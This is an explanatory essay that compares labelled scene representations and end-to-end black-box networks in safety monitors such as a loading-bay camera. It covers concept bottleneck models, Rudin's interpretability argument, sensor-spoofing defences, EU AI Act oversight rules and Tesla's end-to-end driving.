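# Labelled Scene Representations and Black-Box Perception in Safety-Critical Monitoring

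## What a safety monitor does, and two ways to build one

A safety monitor is a system that watches a scene or a machine and reports danger to a person or another system. Engineers build them for warehouses, underground mines, aircraft landing systems and self-driving cars. Many monitors now use neural networks to process camera or laser data, and engineers can build these in two ways. In the first, the software turns the sensor data into a description in words, such as a list of the people and vehicles present, and assesses danger from that description. In the second, one network goes straight from the sensor data to an assessment of danger, with no intermediate step that a person could read. Engineers disagree about which method is safer, and some combine them.

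### Three monitoring arrangements

"Monitoring" covers several jobs. In the most familiar one, software watches a scene and alerts a person. EU-OSHA's *Event recognition for improved safety management*, a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes one such product, made by an Irish manufacturer, that connects to a site's existing security cameras. Health and safety staff write rules for their own site, and the software logs events that break them, such as a vehicle above the speed limit or a worker without a high-visibility vest. The operator is the person who receives the output and can act on it.

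A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI system while that system is running. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that check for violations of specific safety properties and trigger a corrective action. In one example, emergency braking, a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. Braking correctly therefore depends on the network that tells the two apart, and the monitor is meant to catch that network's mistakes.

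Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply runtime monitoring to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A monitor there might reject an image because the conditions lie outside those the designers specified, the image differs too much from the training images, or the network's internal activity suggests an error. Often no person is involved, but needless interventions are still a problem because they take the perception system out of use. Engineers call this a loss of *availability*, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a good runtime monitor as one that raises safety without reducing availability.

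Finally, a person can supervise a machine. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes cars that steer, accelerate and brake all the way to a destination while the driver watches and stands ready to take over. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a slower form of supervision, in which an autonomous forklift on a construction site halts when it detects an obstacle in its path and waits for an operator to tell it to resume. Here the person is the monitor, and the machine's displays matter because they help that person work out what the machine is about to do.

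A single site can have all of these. For example, a camera might alert the shift manager, a runtime monitor might check an autonomous forklift's obstacle detector, and a remote operator might restart the forklift after each stop.

### A camera over a loading bay

Loading bays put people on foot close to heavy vehicles. *Loading-bay*, a case from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a site where workers had to cross the bay where trucks reversed. After an accident, the company demolished an unused building to make room for a one-way system.

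Suppose a similar site mounts one camera over its bay and tries two monitors on the same video. The *score monitor* outputs a single number, "danger 0.87". The *labelled monitor* outputs two statements, "worker, within 2 m of, forklift" and "forklift, state, moving", and a rule turns these into an alarm. Both monitors are invented, but each resembles real systems.

### Inside the score monitor

The score monitor is an end-to-end model, a single network that learns to go from sensor data to final output with no labelled stage that the output must pass through. The term is best known from driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast end-to-end driving with the older modular pipeline, in which separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control pass each other readable outputs such as bounding boxes and trajectories. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into steering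 and acceleration commands. During training, engineers measure the error at the final output and adjust all the layers together to reduce it, so the intermediate values become whatever helps produce that output.

The term "end-to-end" is also used more loosely than this. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) includes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep perception, prediction and planning as distinct stages but train them together under a shared objective. Such a system may still have readable intermediate output, which the score monitor lacks.

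What it has there is an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents an input but carries no readable labels. A mine-safety system that Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues (2026) present in *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* shows how one comes about. In an early phase of training, their network condenses a three-dimensional scan of a tunnel into 128 numbers. The training procedure makes two distorted copies of each scan, then adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar lists and different scans get dissimilar ones. Nobody decides what the 57th number stands for. Engineers can still compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

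$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing one vector for a whole image with one for a whole caption captures overall similarity but misses specific spatial relations, such as who is standing behind what.

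A black box is a model whose internal states have no meaning a person can read directly. An engineer could write a rule about one of these states, such as "raise the alarm if number 57 exceeds 3.1", but the rule would have no evident connection to forklifts.

As for the score itself, *VADER* (2025), a system for finding and explaining unusual events in video, has a typical recipe. For each frame $I_i$ it estimates the probability $p_A$ that anything anomalous is happening and, given that something is, the probability $p_{c|A}$ that it is an anomaly of kind $c$. The score is the largest product:

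$$S_i = \max_c \big(p_A(I_i)\cdot p_{c|A}(I_i)\big)$$

With 0.95 for "something is wrong" and 0.92 for the likeliest kind, the frame scores about 0.87.

A system that outputs only a number is not necessarily end-to-end. *MoG-VLM* (2026) also scores video frames between 0 and 1, but it gives a language model a written caption of each frame, and the model bases the score on that caption.

### Inside the labelled monitor

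A labelled representation is an intermediate description of a scene whose parts have human-readable names. The simplest kind is a list of objects. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *LogiScope-VQA*, a test of hazard recognition on real warehouse footage, by having annotators draw boxes around 18 kinds of object, including people and electric forklifts, and record attributes for each. Entries in a working system can hold much more than a name. In the mine monitor, each object has an identity number, a class, a position, dimensions, an orientation, and two confidence scores from the network.

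A scene graph adds the relations between objects. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (2021) defines it as a tuple $SG = (O, R, E)$, where $O$ is the set of objects, each with a category and attributes, $R$ is the set of relationships, and $E$ contains the edges that connect objects through those relationships. In practice people write a graph as a list of triplets of subject, predicate and object. *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) gives "man jumping over fire hydrant" as an example of a relation and "fire hydrant is yellow" as an example of an attribute. The labelled monitor's output has one relation, "within 2 m of", and one attribute of the forklift, "state, moving", which is also written as a triplet. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) likewise gives every object in its laboratory graphs a "State" entry.

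Relations between objects matter because a hazard may not be visible in any single object. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) mentions a worker who is wearing all the required protective equipment but standing behind a reversing forklift. Its graphs also use the value "unknown" for uncertain cases, so a helmet is marked missing only if the camera has a clear view of the worker's head and there is high confidence that no helmet is on it.

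The third common form is a set of concepts, a fixed list of named judgements about the scene as a whole. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to this. For each image and each safety rule, including rules on forklift use, the answer is "complied", "violated" or "not applicable". Concept bottleneck models also use this form, and compute their output from the named judgements alone.

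Take one moment at the loading bay, with two workers, one moving forklift and one parked forklift. The same facts look like this in each form:

| Representation | The loading bay at one moment |
|---|---|
| Object list | worker 1 at (3.1, 4.0); worker 2 at (9.5, 2.2); forklift 1 at (4.2, 5.1), moving; forklift 2 at (12.0, 2.0), parked |
| Scene graph | worker 1, within 2 m of, forklift 1; forklift 1, state, moving; forklift 2, state, parked |
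| Set of concepts | person present: yes; person near a forklift: yes; forklift moving: yes |

If worker 1 walks over to the parked forklift, the positions change in the object list, and the graph links worker 1 to a different vehicle. All three concepts stay at "yes", although nobody is near a moving forklift any more. A designer could add a concept for this case, but would have to think of it beforehand.

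The labelled monitor still contains a black box. It uses a neural network to get from pixels to the word "forklift", and that network's internal representations are embeddings. The monitor counts as labelled because it must base its verdict on the names the network produces.

### What the operator sees, and how each monitor can fail

With the score monitor, the operator sees the live video with a score of 0.87 beside it, and also gets an alarm if the site has set a threshold below that, such as 0.8. The operator has to find the cause. Suppose the forklift's amber beacon was flashing in most of the dangerous training clips. The network may then have learned to associate the beacon with danger, and so give 0.87 to a parked forklift in an empty bay with its beacon on. The operator looks and finds nothing, but can't tell from the score whether they have missed somebody or something harmless has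 raised it.

With the labelled monitor, the operator reads the two statements and the rule that they set off:

$$\text{alarm if } \exists\, w, f:\ \text{worker}(w) \wedge \text{forklift}(f) \wedge \text{dist}(w,f) \le 2\text{ m} \wedge \text{moving}(f)$$

The rule is met when a worker is within two metres of a moving forklift. Ranasinghe and colleagues use a similar rule underground, which triggers an alert when a person comes within 1.5 metres of active equipment.

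The labelled monitor can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose a truck pulls away from the bay while a forklift is still driving in and out of its trailer. HSE's *Safe driving*, a page of guidance on loading and unloading, warns that drivers do leave too early by accident and calls it "extremely dangerous". The alarm stays silent because no worker on foot is within two metres of the forklift and the rule has no clause about trucks.

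### Three meanings of "human-like"

Advocates of both designs like to call them human-like, and they mean different things by it.

A system can resemble people by using human categories. The labelled monitor does this with words such as "worker" and "forklift", which people at the site already use. A system can also reason in human steps, by picking out objects, working out how they relate, and then drawing a conclusion. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) propose a system of this sort in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, adding symbolic structure to perception on the model of how people combine fine visual detail with the wider context of a scene. But the comparison with people can also favour end-to-end systems, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) credits with better mimicking the way human drivers perceive and act at the same time.

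A system can also be human-like by making the errors people make. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines human-like behaviour partly by its patterns of error and uncertainty, whereas *human-level* performance only requires matching human accuracy. The paper borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and its physical machinery. A machine can resemble people at one of these levels but not the others.

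A monitor can therefore fit one of these meanings without fitting another. The labelled monitor could mistake a shrink-wrapped pallet for a worker, an error few people would make, and still report it in human vocabulary. The score monitor has no human categories, but if its designers trained it on the ratings of tired security guards, it could pick up the guards' blind spots. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar effect in driving, where models that learn by imitating people tend to reproduce "human-style biases". People rarely want a system to make human errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models, expresses hope for systems that reason as people do while avoiding the pitfalls of human thought, which would fit the second meaning but not the third.

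### Readable, causally faithful, accurate, trusted

"The operator can see why the alarm went off" sounds like a single claim. It can mean at least four things.

An output is *readable* if the operator can tell what its parts refer to. "Worker, within 2 m of, forklift" is readable, unlike a 128-number embedding. "Danger 0.87" is an odd case because anyone can understand it, but it doesn't refer to anything specific in the bay.

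An explanation is *causally faithful* if the reasons it gives are the quantities the system actually used to compute its output. Deleting "forklift, state, moving" from the labelled monitor's statements stops the alarm, so they pass this test. Suppose the vendor of the score monitor adds a language model that captions the frame "worker near forklift" after the score has reached 0.87. The operator's screen would look much like the labelled monitor's, but deleting the caption would leave the score at 0.87. Even the labelled monitor's statements explain only the alarm, not why the network applied the name "worker" to a particular patch of pixels.

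A monitor is accurate when its output agrees with what is happening in the bay. A labelled monitor has two accuracies, one for its labels and one for its alarms. If the network mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker, the explanation is false, even though it is readable and causally faithful. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can also give wrong outputs with high confidence. A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of danger only if about 87 of every 100 moments with that score are dangerous, and a scale from 0 to 1 does not guarantee this.

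Whether a monitor is *trusted* depends on the people around it. EU-OSHA ties workers' trust to a clear explanation from management that the cameras are there to prevent accidents, not to track performance. That explanation has no effect on how well the software detects forklifts. People can also trust a system to catch risks it doesn't cover. In the same case study, EU-OSHA warns that safety officers may attend only to the risks the software highlights. An operator who has watched the labelled monitor identify forty forklifts correctly may stop looking out for the truck that pulls away early.

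## The case for labelled structure

Advocates of labelled structure in safety systems mostly point to what people can do with the labels. An operator can compare each label with the scene and correct any that are wrong. An investigator can trace a failure to the stage that caused it. A site can apply a safety requirement as its own staff worded it, and a regulator can work out who should be held responsible for an accident. These arguments rest on different premises, so one can hold for a given monitor when another does not.

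### Rudin's argument

Much of the debate goes back to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start, instead of the usual practice of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her examples come mainly from courts and hospitals.

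Rudin's main objection is that the explanatory model can't be completely faithful to the black box. If it were, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. So the two differ on some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases.

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that they work the same way, because they can produce the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, because COMPAS could be using age and criminal history, which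 correlate with race in the data, in a way that a linear model fails to capture.

The score monitor at the loading bay could mislead people in the same way. If workers are usually near the forklift when its beacon is on, a second model could accurately predict a score that depends on the beacon and still output "worker near forklift".

Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but they don't show how those parts affect it. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A heat map of the loading bay might highlight the forklift without showing the operator whether its movement, beacon or colour had raised the score.

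Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and explanation necessarily conflict, which answers the standard objection that accuracy matters more. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. More inputs also create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has at least one error about 73% of the time. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and fixing them.

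She also gives a general reason to expect good interpretable models to exist. A finite dataset often allows many different models with close to the best accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Most of this evidence concerns tables whose columns already have names. A camera produces pixels, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her example is a network that chooses a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and weighting the similarities. Those comparisons are a causally faithful explanation of the choice, although the parts have no names. The labelled monitor's names come from a black box, and it would sit somewhere in the middle of the spectrum of interpretability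 that Rudin describes. Her argument supports the monitor only if it can perform about as well as the black box it would replace.

### How researchers and lawmakers have responded

Rudin soon restated the argument more strongly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she wrote with David Carlson, questions whether a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, where "even one false negative or one false positive could be too many".

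The original article became a standard reference for people who build interpretable models, but later image experiments only partly support its claim about accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared readable models with end-to-end ones. The readable models did slightly better at grading knee x-rays and somewhat worse at identifying birds.

Lawmakers have been more cautious than Rudin. She suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" where an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggested requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, includes neither rule. Article 14 in the European Commission's current text, which covers human oversight,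 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which leaves room for the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin opposes.

### Comparing a label with the scene

An operator can check the labelled monitor's statements against the video one at a time. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who wants to question a model's arthritis grade in the same way: "did it deem the space between the knee joints too narrow?"

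Readable inputs can also show what a system leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see the gap. Likewise, a safety officer who reads the labelled monitor's rule can see that it has no clause about trucks pulling away.

This argument holds only if the operator can see what the label describes, has time to look, and understands the label as the annotators did. The view of the scene matters most. If the operator has only the same camera view as the network, a pillar that hides a worker from the network also hides the worker from the operator. Operators can also catch false labels more easily than missing ones. An operator can check "forklift 2, state, parked" in a second, but a person the network has overlooked has no label, so the operator has to search the whole picture.

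### Tracing a failure to a stage

If a forklift hits a worker and the alarm stays silent, an investigator can compare the labelled monitor's log with the video. If the log lists the moving forklift as parked, the fault lies in perception. If the log correctly records a moving forklift and a worker 2.4 metres away, the network worked correctly and the two-metre limit was too short. More training footage won't fix that limit. The score monitor's log contains only a low number, which doesn't distinguish between these faults.

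Rudin makes a similar argument about troubleshooting. She cites a network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She argues that adding an explanation model to such a network may not help, because engineers then have two models to troubleshoot.

This argument holds only if the verdict depends on the logged labels alone. Some designs also give the final stage a direct connection to the image, which can improve accuracy when the list of labels is incomplete. In those designs, an investigator who finds every label correct still can't rule out that something in the image influenced the verdict through the direct connection.

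### How a concept bottleneck model works

Correcting a label is harder than reading it, because the correction has to change the output. A concept bottleneck model makes this possible by computing its output from named concepts alone. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$, such as the $d$ pixel values of an image, into $k$ predicted concepts $\hat{c}$. The predictor $f$ turns those concepts into the output $\hat{y}$:

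$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)), \qquad g:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^k, \quad f:\mathbb{R}^k \to \mathbb{R}$$

The predictor never receives $x$. Engineers can make such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to $k$ units and training each unit to match one concept. Training requires examples that people have annotated with the concepts $c$ and the correct output $y$, but the trained model needs only $x$.

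Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the output and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$. In *independent* training, the encoder and the predictor learn separately, and the predictor learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

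In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, in the same way. The predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions $\hat{g}(x)$, mistakes included. In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f},\hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

$\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives to the concepts. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle layer can encode anything useful. As it grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

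The choice affects what a concept's value means. Suppose the encoder at the loading bay tends to give slow-moving forklifts a "moving" value of 0.2. A predictor trained on true concepts treats 0.2 as "probably parked" and lowers its risk estimate. For a predictor trained sequentially, the training data include many cases in which 0.2 came before a near miss, so it may learn to treat 0.2 as a warning. This could make the alarm more accurate but the label more misleading, since an operator who reads 0.2 will still take the forklift to be parked. Concept leakage, in which a value carries information beyond its name, can arise in this way.

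### What the concepts cost in accuracy

For the x-ray task, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays and ten concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. For the bird task, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray column below gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade, and the bird column gives the share of wrong answers.

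| Training | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, using the concepts did not make predictions worse. The sequential model also matched an end-to-end model while training on only about a quarter as much data. This may be because radiologists already use these concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, using the concepts lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points, and by more than six with independent or sequential training.

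Engineers can also try to recover concepts from a finished end-to-end network by training a simple linear model on its internal values. On the bird attributes, this gave an error of about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

Another bird experiment is relevant to the flashing beacon problem. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, gave each species its own kind of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end model's error was 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' errors were between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training photographs showed it against many backgrounds and the bottleneck models couldn't link it to just one. Koh and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test. If the beacon flashed in every training clip of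 a moving forklift, the encoder might well learn to detect "moving" from the beacon.

### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention is a person's correction of a predicted concept, after which the model recomputes its output. Take a small bottleneck model for the loading bay with two concepts, *near* (a worker is near the forklift) and *moving* (the forklift is moving), each between 0 and 1. Its predictor is

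$$\text{danger} = \sigma(4 \cdot \text{near} + 4 \cdot \text{moving} - 6), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With these weights, the predictor behaves like a soft version of the rule "near and moving". If one concept is 1 and the other is 0, it outputs $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12. If both are 1, it outputs $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88.

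Now suppose a worker is standing beside a forklift that has just started to roll. The encoder outputs near = 0.9 and moving = 0.2, so the danger score is low:

$$\sigma(4 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.2 - 6) = \sigma(-1.6) \approx 0.17$$

The operator sees the wheels turning and changes *moving* to 1:

$$\sigma(4 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 1 - 6) = \sigma(1.6) \approx 0.83$$

If the site's threshold is 0.8, the alarm now goes off. The operator also learns why it was silent before, because changing one value reversed the result. The correction changes only a value inside the model, so setting *moving* to 0 would lower the score without stopping the forklift.

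This argument depends on the model computing its output from the concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained a model that predicted the concepts alongside the output. It had the lowest error on the bird task, 16.2%, but correcting one of its concepts does not change its output.

Koh and colleagues measured how much corrections help by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. When every x-ray concept was replaced, independently trained models gained the most, which is consistent with their predictors having been trained on true concepts.

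Correcting concepts can also increase a model's error. This happened, slightly, when the researchers put the true concepts into a joint x-ray model trained with $\lambda$ at only 0.01. The values in its middle layer had stopped matching the concepts they were named after, so the true values were the wrong inputs for its predictor. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a follow-up study, also reports that its results depend heavily on $\lambda$. Even good alignment between predicted and true concepts isn't quite enough to make corrections work well. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped less with a linear x-ray predictor than with a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. The loading-bay predictor is also linear, apart from its final sigmoid.

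These corrections used recorded values in place of a person, to simulate an expert who never makes a mistake. User studies have since had real people make the corrections. The x-ray values came mostly from a single radiologist and so included some human error, but that radiologist was not working with the model or under time pressure.

The main problem with corrections at a loading bay is lack of time. Koh and colleagues expect corrections to be most useful where the concepts are easier to judge than the answer. For example, someone who can't name a bird may still know that its wings are red. But an operator who can see a forklift rolling towards a worker already knows about the danger, and should shout or press the stop button before correcting a number. Corrections would be more useful when there is more time, for instance when staff review last week's near misses and collect incorrect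 labels for retraining.

### Applying a requirement in words

Safety requirements are usually stated in words, such as "no one on foot within two metres of a moving forklift". An engineer can write that rule directly in terms of the labelled monitor's output. If the site later decides on three metres, the engineer changes one number. Making the same change to the score monitor would mean collecting examples of workers between two and three metres away, marking them as dangerous, retraining the network, and testing whether it had learned the new limit.

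This argument holds only if each important word in the requirement corresponds to something the monitor can measure. "Two metres" and "moving" do, but "keep a safe distance" doesn't until somebody decides what distance is safe, which requires knowledge that no camera supplies.

Rules can also apply to the perception system's own output, as in the neuro-symbolic design of Hallyburton and Pajic, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic. They are concerned with attackers who tamper with a vehicle's sensors, and they describe today's perception networks as "pattern-matchers". In their main example, the attacker alters the data from a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so that another vehicle seems nearer or farther away along the camera's line of sight. A common safeguard projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and measures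 how well it overlaps with the camera's own box:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

The attacker can shift a vehicle's apparent position by more than 40 metres and keep this ratio above 0.9, so the safeguard doesn't detect the attack. Hardening the lidar network doesn't solve the problem, because designers build such networks to recognise a car's shape wherever the car stands, and the false data preserve that shape.

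Hallyburton and Pajic's defence builds a separate scene graph for each sensor. Handwritten geometric functions turn the lidar's boxes into relations such as "in front of" and "close to". A large pretrained model produces a graph from the camera image. Software then matches the objects in the two graphs and marks every object and relation as consistent or inconsistent. Their most detailed example is a simulated street scene in which the attacker had moved a van away from the car. The van's box still fitted the image, but the two graphs differed on where the van was relative to a truck.

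Hallyburton and Pajic base their comparison with human perception on how people use the rest of a scene to interpret an ambiguous or partly hidden object, and notice when things don't fit together. This is a reason to try the design, but the study doesn't test whether the system perceives as people do. A second estimate of the van's position, in a vocabulary that both sensors shared, exposed the attack. A camera network that estimated distances in metres might also have exposed it, without using words.

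Engineers can also use the labels to write rules about which relations are possible. The design includes software that checks each graph against general knowledge about the physical world, but the case study covers only the comparison between sensors. Hallyburton and Pajic call their work early and list several obstacles. The pretrained model is slow and expensive to run, and an attacker who controlled both sensors could defeat the comparison by making them agree. Incomplete or noisy graphs can also lead to wrong conclusions, so the argument holds only if the labels are right often enough for a disagreement to be worth investigating.

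### Holding someone to account

Rudin argues that companies profit from selling black-box models but "are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions", while a prisoner can serve extra years because of a data-entry mistake in a complicated score. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed a proprietary model's ratings of good air quality while people were reporting ash on their cars. Rudin expects that outsiders will never find out what went wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a similar reason for regulation: "it is often not possible to find out why" a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to establish.

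At the loading bay, a log of labels could help divide responsibility among the vendor whose network took a moving forklift for a parked one, the staff who wrote a rule with no clause about trucks, and the operator who dismissed a correct alarm. But accountability also needs a law or contract that sets out who must keep the log, who must act on it, and who has the authority to stop work. Without one, labels could make things worse for the operator, because a company could blame the operator for missing one wrong word among hundreds on a screen.

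Article 14 sets out some of these duties for the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
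- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

None of this requires labels. The score monitor might comply if its provider tested it well, explained its limits, trained the operators and gave them a stop button. Labels would most help operators interpret the output and notice anomalies. Their effect on automation bias is less clear, because operators may find a plausible sentence easier to accept without checking than a bare number. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and record keeping. Providers of systems with readable output therefore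 still have to meet the accuracy requirement.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as critical infrastructure and worker management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

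An autonomous forklift is treated separately because the amendment removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether a stand-alone camera over a loading bay counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on any product it forms part of. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

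## The case for end-to-end perception judged by its results

Supporters of end-to-end perception judge a monitor more by how often its final output is right than by what people can do with its labels. They think a fixed vocabulary discards information the system needs, so they would let one network learn what to notice and then measure how well it performs. Tesla and Wayve, which build self-driving software and have a commercial interest in this argument, have made it at length. Medical researchers have made a related argument about trust.

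### Why Tesla gave up its modules

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the company's choice of an end-to-end system in a talk at the computer vision conference ICCV, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), and in a post on X soon afterwards. Tesla's software used to have explicit modules. Now one network takes in video from the car's cameras, along with data such as speed and route, and outputs the next driving action without needing an explicit list of vehicles and road edges.

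Elluswamy argues that human values are very hard to write down as rules. One of his examples is a large puddle on a two-way road, which a driver can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he described how a rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the driver would be able to see it. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he called such choices "mini-trolley problems" in the post. Tesla handles them by training the network on what human drivers do.

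This is a good argument against handwritten decisions but a weaker one against labels. A labelled system could report the width of the puddle, the empty lane and the length of visible road, and a second network could learn from human drivers what to do with those facts. Training on human driving also teaches a network people's bad habits, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out.

Elluswamy's complaint about the interface between modules does apply to labels. In the post, whose opening the blogger qwagrox reproduces, he calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". In the ICCV talk he added that it can lose critical information, including the perception module's uncertainty. He showed a Tesla waiting for a line of chickens, including one straggler, to cross the road, and another reversing and driving around geese that were standing still. The birds' leg movements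 indicated whether they meant to cross. In the 2026 talk he asked whether a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" for this.

He also argues for training the whole network at once. Suppose a perception stage with adjustable weights $\theta$ turns an image into an intermediate description $z$, and a planning stage turns $z$ into an action $a$. If $L$ is the error in the action, end-to-end training adjusts the perception weights according to

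$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle term measures how much the action depends on each part of the description, so perception improves most where mistakes would affect the driving. A separately trained perception module has its own target, such as drawing accurate boxes, so a half-metre error may count the same for a car parked across the street as for a child stepping off the kerb. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, also names this joint optimisation as the advantage over modular pipelines, in which early errors can accumulate through later stages.

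But joint training doesn't require a black box. Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models jointly, sending the same kind of error signal through named concepts. Labels restrict the forms that $z$ can take, and how much this hurts performance depends on how well the names suit the task.

Elluswamy concedes that explicit modules have a major advantage. Tesla used to prefer them "because it was so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's engineers now have the network produce extra outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. They also replay old failures in a neural-network simulator that generates video for all eight cameras. In one replay, a newer driving network gave more room to a pedestrian whom an older version had passed too closely. The simulated scene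 was missing a stop sign, which Elluswamy considered unimportant for that test. Such a replay can show that a fault is gone, but engineers may still not know what caused it.

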